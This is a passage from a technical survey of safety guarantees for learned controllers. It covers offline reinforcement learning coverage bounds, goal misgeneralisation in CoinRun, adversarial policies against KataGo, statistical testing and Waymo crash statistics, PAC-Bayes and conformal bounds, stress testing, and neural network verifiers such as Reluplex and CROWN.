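The coefficient enters the error bound in a few steps. The algorithm estimates a value function, which predicts the total future reward from each state and action. If the estimate is right, each value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and any mismatch is called the Bellman error. The error in the new policy's estimated return equals its average Bellman error in the states that the new policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. Training keeps the squared Bellman error small on average over the recorded data. Moving from the data to the new policy's states can multiply this squared average by up to C, so the error in the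 return grows with the square root of C:

error ≤ constant × V/(1 − γ) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

V is the largest possible return, N is the number of candidate value functions, n is the number of recorded steps, and 1 − δ is the confidence. The bound also assumes that the class of candidates is rich enough, in a sense explained below.

With γ = 0.99, returns between 0 and 100, a million candidates and 99% confidence, reducing the error to 1 takes about 1.8 billion steps if C is 1 and 1.8 trillion if C is 1,000, ignoring the constant. If the new policy visits a state-action pair that the data do not contain, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, however much data there is. The gentle expert's recordings lack near misses, so they cannot support such a bound for a policy that brakes late.

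Relying on C is still much better than using importance sampling, an older approach that gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy is more likely to produce than the policy that generated the data. Suppose the data come from choosing between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy always picks the first. Each step doubles the weight of a matching run, so after 100 steps the weight is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, whereas C is only 2 if the actions don't affect the state.

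Learning can still be possible when C is infinite. Jiang and Xie show that a tighter coefficient can stay finite if the value functions have a simple known structure. For example, if an engineer knows that the stopping distance is v²/(2b) but not the value of b, recordings at 10 m/s are enough to predict the stopping distance from 20 m/s. The guarantee depends on the formula still holding at 20 m/s, which the engineer cannot confirm from the recordings.

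Without such structure, coverage limits what any algorithm can guarantee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues for problems with finitely many states. If the data cover the best policy's states and actions, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to C. If they do not, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data. An engineer cannot simply check which case applies because, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, this version of the coefficient depends on the best policy, which is unknown.

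Good coverage isn't always enough either. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) constructed problems with S states but only two actions and two candidate value functions, one of which is correct. The coverage coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, yet any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples returns a policy that falls short of the best one by a fixed fraction of the possible return.

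The difficulty comes from states in the data that no policy can reach. They create misleading correlations, and the algorithm has no way to identify the relevant records. A second theorem covers data that real policies collected, which cannot include such states. The number of samples must then grow either with a power of S, or exponentially with C or the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

These are worst-case results. Training repeatedly replaces each value with the reward plus the discounted next value, and the usual way to avoid the worst case is to assume that applying this update to any function in the class of value functions gives another function in the class. The earlier error bound relies on this assumption. It is much stronger than assuming that the class contains the correct value function, and Foster and colleagues note that adding a single function to the class can break it.

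### Ten cells per dimension

An agent that acts during training can widen its coverage by visiting new states, which makes online learning easier in theory. But there may be far too many states to visit. A drone's state has twelve dimensions if it includes three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Dividing each dimension into ten cells gives 10¹² cells. A training run of 500 million steps, the length Tomilin and colleagues used, can visit at most 0.05% of them. Wagner and colleagues studied some tasks whose states have up to 88 dimensions.

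Ten cells is also a coarse division, so one visit to a cell doesn't show what the policy will do throughout it. For a car with speeds up to 20 m/s, each cell is 2 m/s wide, and the stopping distance under full braking ranges from 32.4 to 40 m within the top cell.

The count alone doesn't prove that a policy will fail. Physics rules out many of the combinations, and a neural network can behave sensibly in cells it never visited in training because they resemble cells it did visit. Learned controllers depend on this generalisation, but it is an empirical tendency, and the training doesn't show where it stops holding.

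In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a simulated car and found no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 sampled runs. They then used a verifier that tracks every state the car could reach and found a possible violation after three time steps. Changing the controller's action in 39 cells was enough for the controller to pass verification. The sampled runs almost never visited several of these cells. Kresse and colleagues note that some of the cells may contain rare failures that sampling missed, while others may be false alarms, since the verifier also includes states that the car can't reach.

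### Competent behaviour with the wrong goal

In an unfamiliar state, a policy may act badly, or it may skilfully pursue a goal the designer never intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. By their definition, it occurs when a policy earns low reward in the new situation and a different goal explains its behaviour better than an arbitrary policy would.

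Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates new levels, so the agent cannot memorise them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, reports that agents trained on enough levels play almost optimally on all of them. But in every level the coin is at the far right. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still ran competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

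This can be hard to see from the score alone. In a repetition of the experiment for *CoinRun* (2023), the agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline that measures how often an agent would hit the coin by accident gave 55.50%, and the small difference could reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive rather than any attempt to reach the coin.

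In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In a different maze, another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys, and it trained where keys were scarce. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

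In each case, the training reward was correct, but the training situations did not distinguish the intended goal from another that earned the same reward. "Go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level, so no amount of further training on those levels would have penalised going right. Similarly, if every obstacle in training stood behind a painted stop line, a braking policy might learn to brake for the line instead of the obstacle.

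### Opponents who look for the gaps

Go is a harder test, because its rules provide a perfect simulator and a program can generate as much experience as its makers' computing budget allows. KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human professional, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo. The opponent played against a fixed copy of the program and adjusted its strategy until it won.

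The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not a strong player by ordinary standards. Its most effective strategy is to let KataGo form a large ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups and then capture the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. The same strategy worked against other strong programs that the opponent had never trained against, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

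Self-play covers the positions that arise between good players, and KataGo is extremely reliable in those. Ordinary opponents almost never create the positions that expose its weakness, so a measure of average strength would barely reflect the weakness. Most physical systems face no opponent who has studied them, so the 97% figure is a poor guide to how often a robot or a car will fail in normal use. It is relevant to task-wide guarantees, which have to hold even for the disturbances that a determined opponent would choose.

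### Wider randomised training

There is good evidence that training on more varied situations helps. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

The variety needed depends on the task, though. Langosco and colleagues started with a maze where the target was always in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the region where it could appear. The agent improved, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

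Training must also vary the feature the policy might be relying on, so the designer has to know or guess what that feature is. CoinRun's levels already differed in layout, obstacles and enemies, but this didn't help until someone varied the position of the coin.

Randomisation can work very well for a hazard that the designer can name and simulate. Suppose a crash on an icy road carries a penalty of 1,000. If ice appears in one training run out of 100,000, the policy may keep braking late, as in the earlier calculation. If the designer puts ice in one run out of 100, a policy that crashes on it loses an average of 10 per run, and the crashes appear in practically every batch, so training pushes the policy strongly towards avoiding them. A policy that can't tell ice from dry asphalt will have to drive cautiously on both.

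Randomisation is much less likely to produce failures that need several unusual conditions at once. Suppose the designer randomises ten features independently, each with ten equally likely settings. A failure that depends on three particular settings appears in one run in 1,000 on average, while one that depends on eight appears in one in 100 million. The objective is still an average over the randomised situations, so a policy can accept a rare crash if it gains enough reward elsewhere.

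A designer can train a policy against failures as an opponent finds them, rather than wait for training to reach them by chance. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this approach in Go. One defence trained the program on hand-made positions of the ring type, another alternated between training new attackers and training the program to beat them, and a third replaced the program's network with one of a different design. Some defences stopped the attacks already known, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring strategy.

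## What test runs can prove, and how a change of conditions voids it

An engineer can test a finished policy without considering how it learned. If the test runs resemble the runs in use, they can show, at a stated confidence, that the probability of failure per run is below some number p.

### The rule of three

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. If p were above 3/n, n runs would therefore all succeed less than 5% of the time. So after n runs that all succeed, one can claim with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

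So 300 clean runs give a bound of 1%, and a bound of one in a million needs about 3 million. At ten seconds per approach, the braking car would need 347 days of non-stop driving to complete 3 million runs. One failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so a single crash in 300 runs gives a bound of 1.6%.

The rule assumes the engineer chose the policy before the test. Suppose a team trains 200 candidates that each crash in 1.5% of runs, and tests each one 300 times. About two of them will have a clean record by luck, and the 1% bound is false for both. If the team repairs a policy after a crash, the repaired policy is a new one, and its count of clean runs starts again from zero.

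Independence between runs is easy to lose. Suppose one day in a hundred is icy and the policy always crashes on ice. If the team drives 30 approaches on each of ten days, it has 300 runs but only ten samples of the weather. The chance of meeting no ice, and so seeing no crashes, is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, instead of the roughly 5% on which the rule of three is based.

### Tens of trials on a robot

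Tests on physical robots are slow because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt, and many laboratories make only 10 or 20 attempts per task. Twenty successes out of twenty show, at 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above 86%.

Joseph Vincent and colleagues proposed a more careful procedure for cloned policies in 2024. The engineer sets a confidence level and computes a lower bound on performance under the conditions of the trials. For tasks that either succeed or fail, the bound is on the success rate. For graded scores, it covers the whole distribution, so it can also show how often the robot does very badly.

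In 2025 the Toyota Research Institute reported an unusually large evaluation of manipulation policies trained on many tasks, with about 1,800 trials on physical robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. It typically ran each policy 50 times per task on hardware and 200 times in simulation. The trial order was random, and the hardware operators did not know which policy was in control, so they could not favour one by placing the objects more conveniently.

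These numbers still leave wide intervals. For a policy that succeeds in 90% of its trials, the standard exact 95% intervals are:

| Trials | Successes | Interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 94% |

If one policy succeeds in 45 of 50 trials and another in 40 of 50, the difference is too small to show that the first is better. The same success rates, 90% and 80%, would be enough over 200 trials each. A team that checks the comparison after every trial and stops as soon as it looks significant will too often claim a difference that doesn't exist. In 2025, David Snyder and colleagues proposed a test that accounts for this repeated checking, so the team can stop early when the difference is large.

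Test runs can show which of two policies folds a shirt more reliably, but they fall far short of showing that a policy fails as rarely as society expects of aircraft or cars.

### Test hours and test miles

Targets for life-critical software are typically failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing for such a target would take. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would occur after 1.14 million years on average with one copy on test, and after 114 years with 10,000 copies.

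Testers usually repair faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also examined models that extrapolate from this progress. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once they had removed 23. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Running tests faster than real time can make this feasible for a system that handles one input a day, but not for flight controllers, which handle ten or more per second.

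*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes the corresponding calculation for cars, in miles. Americans suffered 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

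A real fleet will have failures, and then it needs many more miles. To estimate a rate to within 20%, one has to observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, failures. Kalra and Paddock's results, all at 95% confidence, were:

| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
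| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The required distance grows quickly as the two rates approach each other. If driverless cars cut deaths by 5% instead of 20%, detecting the improvement takes 215 billion miles. Detecting larger differences takes far fewer miles, which is why evidence about injuries and crashes became available sooner than Kalra and Paddock's wording might suggest.

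### The record of driverless cars

The largest real case is Waymo, whose cars carry passengers in several US cities without a driver. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, which is close to the 275 million in the first row of the table, but the table's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo includes deaths in a category for serious injuries or worse, and gives no separate result for fatal crashes because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant one.

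The evidence is already strong for serious injuries. Waymo's cars had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the company's benchmark for human drivers, or about 3 where the benchmark rate would give 58. An observed count of 3 is compatible with an expected count of 0.6 to 8.8, so luck can't explain the difference. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent, at 0.67 per million miles against 3.77.

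These are the company's own figures, but it publishes the underlying data, and a journal has reviewed an earlier analysis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 99%. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

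The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has independently compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. The main difficulty is that driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report real crashes. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024 (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive.

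Allowing for chance alone, Waymo's rate could be between about 1.0 and 1.6. Deciding which crashes count adds further uncertainty, but Teoh and colleagues would have to have missed about 140 reportable crashes to erase the difference.

The results by city are much less stable. IIHS found Waymo's rate 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin comparison used only about 555,000 Waymo miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate for the four cities, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or less changes the result by nearly half. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes cover a longer period and use a benchmark adjusted to the streets it uses most. They show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%), the reverse of the IIHS order.

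Empty driverless cars complicate the comparison of injuries with human-driven cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger on board. Among crashes above a severity threshold, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human-driven cars. Jang attributes about 42% of this gap to the empty cars. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is on board, fell by about as much as injuries.

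The choice of human benchmark made little difference in an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the analysis, which found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

Waymo's record doesn't apply to other companies' systems, and most of those companies publish no mileage. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. At that rate, observing the 96 crashes needed for 20% precision would take only about 32,000 miles.

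The record also does not fully describe Waymo's own next release or next city. The statistics pool many software versions and describe the whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars in unusual situations. They cover only surface streets, in cities with little or no snow.

### When the conditions change

Suppose the road is icy in 0.1% of test approaches, and the braking policy always crashes on ice and never crashes otherwise. The probability that 300 test runs all succeed is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. If they do, the engineer will claim a failure rate below 1%, which is true under the test conditions. But if the company launches in a colder city where 5% of approaches are icy, one approach in twenty will end in a crash.

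Two inequalities limit how much worse things can get. The first uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. "The run ends in failure" is one such event, so

failure probability in use ≤ failure probability in testing + total variation distance.

If testing gives a 1% bound on the failure rate and the distance is 0.05, the bound during deployment is 6%. In the icy city, the distance is 0.049 and the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, the largest increase the inequality allows.

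The second inequality uses a ratio, much like the coverage coefficient in offline reinforcement learning. If no conditions are more than k times as frequent in use as in testing, then

failure probability in use ≤ k × failure probability in testing.

Ice became 50 times as frequent, so this inequality gives 50 × 0.1%, which is again 5%. But the engineer doesn't know the true failure rate of 0.1%, only the 1% bound. With 1% in place of 0.1%, the inequality gives 50%, far worse than the 5.9% from total variation.

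For very small failure rates, the comparison reverses, and the ratio gives the tighter bound. Suppose 3 million clean runs have shown that the failure rate is below one in a million. If every condition at most doubles in frequency, the bound becomes two in a million. If the engineer knows only that the total variation distance is at most 0.05, the bound becomes about 5%, and more runs under the old conditions cannot bring it below that. But the ratio, like the coverage coefficient, is infinite when use includes a condition that never occurred in testing, such as snow.

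Engineers seldom know either number. Before launch, they have no recordings of actual use. Afterwards, there are too many combinations of conditions to compare directly, and the logs may omit the feature that matters, such as worn paint on a stop line. Even for a condition the logs record, 3,000 approaches without it show only that it occurs in less than 0.1% of approaches. The policy can also cause a shift if other drivers learn that the car always yields and start to cut in front of it.

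An engineer can assume a limit on the shift and state it next to the bound. A claim such as "below 2%, provided that no weather is more than twice as common as in testing" can at least be checked, and the operator can withdraw the car when the forecast suggests the condition won't hold.

### Bounds for a new environment, a new run or a new state

The rule of three applies only if the policy is already fixed and the test runs played no part in training. With PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the same environments can be used both to train the policy and to compute its guarantee. Anirudha Majumdar and co-authors adapted these bounds to robot policies and applied them to tasks that included flying a small drone between obstacles.

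The designer starts with a prior P₀, a probability distribution over policies that the designer chooses before seeing the training environments. Training on N environments turns it into a new distribution P, and the robot draws its policy from P. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the environments are independent samples from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ

expected cost in a new environment ≤ average training cost + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

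KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved P from the prior. The term penalises a policy for fitting its training environments too closely.

Suppose the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the policy crashes in 1% of 1,000 training environments, and the KL divergence is 5. At 99% confidence, the square-root term adds 8.3 percentage points, so the bound on the crash rate is 9.3%. Reducing that margin to one percentage point takes about 80,000 environments. If the policy never crashed in the 1,000 environments, a sharper version of the bound gives 1.4%, which is about the best this kind of argument can provide.

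A prior that already performs well helps a great deal, because training then has to change it less. Allen Ren, Sushant Veer and Majumdar used demonstrations to obtain such a prior. Their method first learns a distribution over policies from an expert's behaviour, then adjusts it in new environments to minimise the bound. They applied it to grasping mugs, pushing objects and indoor navigation. Their bound concerns success at the task itself, so it avoids one weakness of the behaviour-cloning bounds, which only compare the learner with its expert.

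Conformal prediction puts an error margin around a prediction. Lars Lindemann and colleagues used it for robots that plan their way among pedestrians. An existing model predicts where each pedestrian will walk. The engineer records n calibration runs, notes the largest prediction error in each, and sorts these errors. If the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 runs is equally likely, then

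probability (new error ≤ the k-th smallest recorded error) ≥ k/(n + 1).

With 99 runs, the 95th smallest prediction error gives the margin for a 95% guarantee. If that error is 0.8 m, the car keeps an extra 0.8 m from each predicted position. In at least 95% of new runs, the pedestrians stay within 0.8 m of their predicted positions throughout, and the car avoids them as long as its planner can always find a path that keeps the extra distance.

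Lindemann and colleagues originally calibrated each time step separately and divided the permitted failure probability among the steps. If the total is 5% and there are 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%, which requires at least 399 calibration runs. Calibrating on the largest error in each run requires only 19 runs.

The 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as new runs. With 99 calibration runs, about one set in ten gives a margin that holds in fewer than 92% of new runs. The method also assumes that pedestrians walk as they did in the recordings. If they hesitate or speed up because of the car's new behaviour, the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs.

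The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced in control engineering, chooses a design that works in every one of N random samples and bounds the chance that it fails in a new one. For a convex optimisation problem with m adjustable parameters, the probability that the chosen design fails in more than a fraction ε of new cases is at most

Σ (from i = 0 to m − 1) of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i),

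where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N.

For example, an engineer samples 300 combinations of road surface and brake wear, and picks the shortest braking distance that stops the car from 20 m/s in all of them. The braking distance is the only parameter, so the sum is (1 − ε)^300, which is the rule of three again. At 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of new combinations need a longer distance. With ten parameters, the same claim needs about 1,570 samples. If there are more parameters than samples, the sum equals 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, so the method can't cover a large neural network directly. Engineers can still use it for a few settings around a fixed network, such as a safety margin.

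All of these guarantees concern a random new case, and what counts as a case depends on what the engineer sampled:

| Method | What the engineer samples | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Test runs of a fixed policy | A new run |
| PAC-Bayes | Training environments | A new environment, on average over the random policy |
| Conformal prediction | Calibration runs | A new run, on average over calibration sets |
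| Scenario approach | Environments, disturbances or single states | A new sample of the same kind |

Testing individually sampled states supports the weakest claim about a whole run, because small failure probabilities add up over the run's steps and the states along a run don't follow the sampling distribution. Safety certificates checked only on sampled states have the same problem.

### Searching for rare failures

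In a simulator, engineers can make dangerous conditions more common than they are in use, then correct the estimated failure rate by importance sampling, the same reweighting that offline reinforcement learning applies to recorded runs. If p(x) is the probability of a disturbance x in use and q(x) is its probability in the simulation, each failure has weight p(x)/q(x), and the estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of runs.

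Suppose the road is icy in one approach out of 1,000 and the policy crashes in 1% of icy approaches, so the true crash rate is 10⁻⁵. Then 10,000 ordinary simulations would produce 0.1 crashes on average. If half the simulations are icy instead, about 50 crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002/10,000 = 10⁻⁵, with a typical error of about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need 5 million runs for the same precision.

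The method depends on making the right conditions more common. If crashes also happen in a combination of low sun and wet tarmac that q makes rarer than in use, most simulations miss them and the estimate is too low. The results don't show this error, because a batch without such crashes looks the same as one from a policy that never has them. When there are disturbances at every step, the weights multiply, as in offline learning, and a few runs can dominate the estimate.

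Adaptive stress testing automatically searches for conditions that make a system fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it to test a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. A search algorithm, often reinforcement learning, controls the disturbances instead of the vehicle. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances reduce its total reward more. At the end, it receives a large bonus if the system failed, or otherwise a penalty that depends on how far the system was from failing. The search therefore tends towards the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure.

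Suppose the errors in the braking car's gap sensor follow a normal distribution. A crash might result from one error of four standard deviations, or from five in a row of 1.5 standard deviations each. The five smaller errors are about eleven times as likely, so an engineer would probably want to know about them first.

A failure found by such a search proves that the simulated system can fail, and engineers can often repair the cause. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence of safety. The search doesn't draw its runs at random from the conditions of use, so the rule of three doesn't apply, and 10,000 runs without a failure don't show that the failure probability is below 3/10,000. The algorithm may have settled on one kind of near miss and never tried another, or the simulator may leave out the effect that causes the crash.

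## Proving properties of the network alone

Testing leaves most inputs untried, no matter how many runs an engineer makes. A network verifier instead checks a single-step property over a whole region of inputs. It treats the trained network as a function f and checks whether any x in the input set X gives an output f(x) in the forbidden set Y.

If a policy chooses between a few actions, the network usually computes a score for each, and Y contains every output in which the unsafe action has the best score. For the braking car, Y can be a range of braking rates. The rule "brake fully whenever d is less than v²/10 + 0.1v" keeps the car safe, but its boundary is a curve, and most verifiers accept only sets with straight edges. An engineer can cover the region with boxes. One box covers speeds from 18 to 20 m/s and gaps from 0 to 42 m, and within it any braking rate below 5 m/s² is forbidden.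 Ten boxes of this width cover every speed up to 20 m/s. The boxes make the car somewhat overcautious, because at 18 m/s the rule requires full braking only below 34.2 m, but the box requires it from 42 m.

### Solving for a counterexample

Most of the networks that verifiers handle well are built from ReLUs, units that compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once every ReLU's case is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly find an input that leads to Y or show that there is none. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

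Reluplex, the 2017 solver, avoids trying most of these. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It first looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, ignoring the link between each ReLU's input and output. It then picks a ReLU whose values don't match (say, an input of 3 and an output of 1), corrects one of them, and adjusts other values so that the linear constraints hold again. Reluplex splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only if the same ReLU keeps needing correction. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists. Its successor, Marabou, works similarly.

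Mixed-integer programming gives the same problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Each ReLU gets a variable b that can only be 0 or 1. If its input z lies between l (below zero) and u (above zero), these constraints describe its output y exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × b, y ≤ z − l × (1 − b)

Setting b = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting b = 1 forces y to equal z. If the engineer can show beforehand that z never changes sign, the ReLU needs no b, so tight bounds on z make the problem much smaller.

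These solvers are sound, meaning they never report an unsafe network as safe, and complete, meaning they always reach an answer given enough time. Both properties assume exact arithmetic and a bug-free solver.

### Propagating bounds

It is often quicker to compute a set that contains every output the network can produce from X, and possibly others. If this over-approximation doesn't overlap Y, the property holds. If it lies wholly inside Y, the property is definitely violated, and Marzari and colleagues use this as their test for a violation. If it only partly overlaps Y, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce any of the outputs in the overlap.

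For example, take the small network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

The network's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so its true range is [0, 1]. Suppose negative outputs are forbidden.

Interval propagation computes a lowest and a highest value at each stage. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. This interval overlaps the forbidden set, although the network is safe. The overlap arises because the bounds for the two ReLUs are computed separately, although both receive the same x. An output of 2 would need x = 2 in the first ReLU and x ≤ 1 in the second.

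Linear bound propagation, the method behind CROWN, keeps this information by bounding each ReLU with straight lines in x. The first ReLU is always on here, so it equals x exactly. The second has an input z = x − 1 that runs from −1 to 1, and its output never rises above the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), which is x/2. Therefore

y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0,

and the property holds.

To bound y from above, the verifier needs a line below the second ReLU. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. Setting α = 0 gives y ≤ x, which reaches 2, while α = 1 gives y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1, the true maximum. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

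The lines still leave gaps. At x = 1 the second ReLU outputs 0, but its upper line is at 0.5. Over many layers such gaps add up, and the final bounds can become too loose to prove anything.

### Branch and bound

Splitting the input region tightens the bounds. If the verifier splits [0, 2] at x = 1, even plain intervals can prove that y is never negative in the example. On the lower half, ReLU(x − 1) is always 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. On the upper half, subtracting [0, 1] from [1, 2] gives [0, 2]. Neither interval contains a negative number. The upper half's interval is still too wide, since y is exactly 1 there. Linear bounds give this exact value without further splitting, because both ReLUs are active and x − (x − 1) = 1.

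Branch and bound automates this. The verifier computes bounds for a region and discards the region if the bounds prove it safe. Otherwise, it splits the region and repeats the process on each part, until no regions remain or it finds a real counterexample.

Splitting the inputs works well for the braking car, which has only two, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image just once would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Verifiers for larger networks therefore split on ReLUs, with one branch for "on" and one for "off". The verifier α,β-CROWN includes each branch's on-or-off assumption in its linear bounds and runs the calculations on a graphics processor. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this combination now dominates the field's annual competition.

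### Why no verifier is always fast

The *Reluplex* paper also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. The proof encodes 3-SAT, a logic problem known to be NP-hard, as a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The example clause fails only when A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0, so ReLU(B − A − C) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the network can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these terms zero. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists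 believe no algorithm can do.

This describes the worst case. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and half of the formulas have a solution. In the 2026 edition, four tools solved all 100 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

In practice, the difficulty comes mostly from ReLUs whose bounds don't establish that they are always on or always off. One benchmark demonstrates this with a network rewritten to compute the same function with more of these undetermined ReLUs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the benchmark's questions, while the next best tool settled 35%.

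### The ACAS Xu networks

The ACAS Xu networks have been a standard test for verifiers since Reluplex. The lookup table they approximate needs more than 2 GB of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. The 45 networks have about 13,000 parameters each, so at four bytes per parameter they take up 2.3 MB in total, about a thousandth as much. An engineer can inspect the table entry by entry, but a network also gives advice for all the situations between the entries.

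Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until vertical separation is lost, which has nine. Each network receives the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds. It then scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system issues the one with the lowest score.

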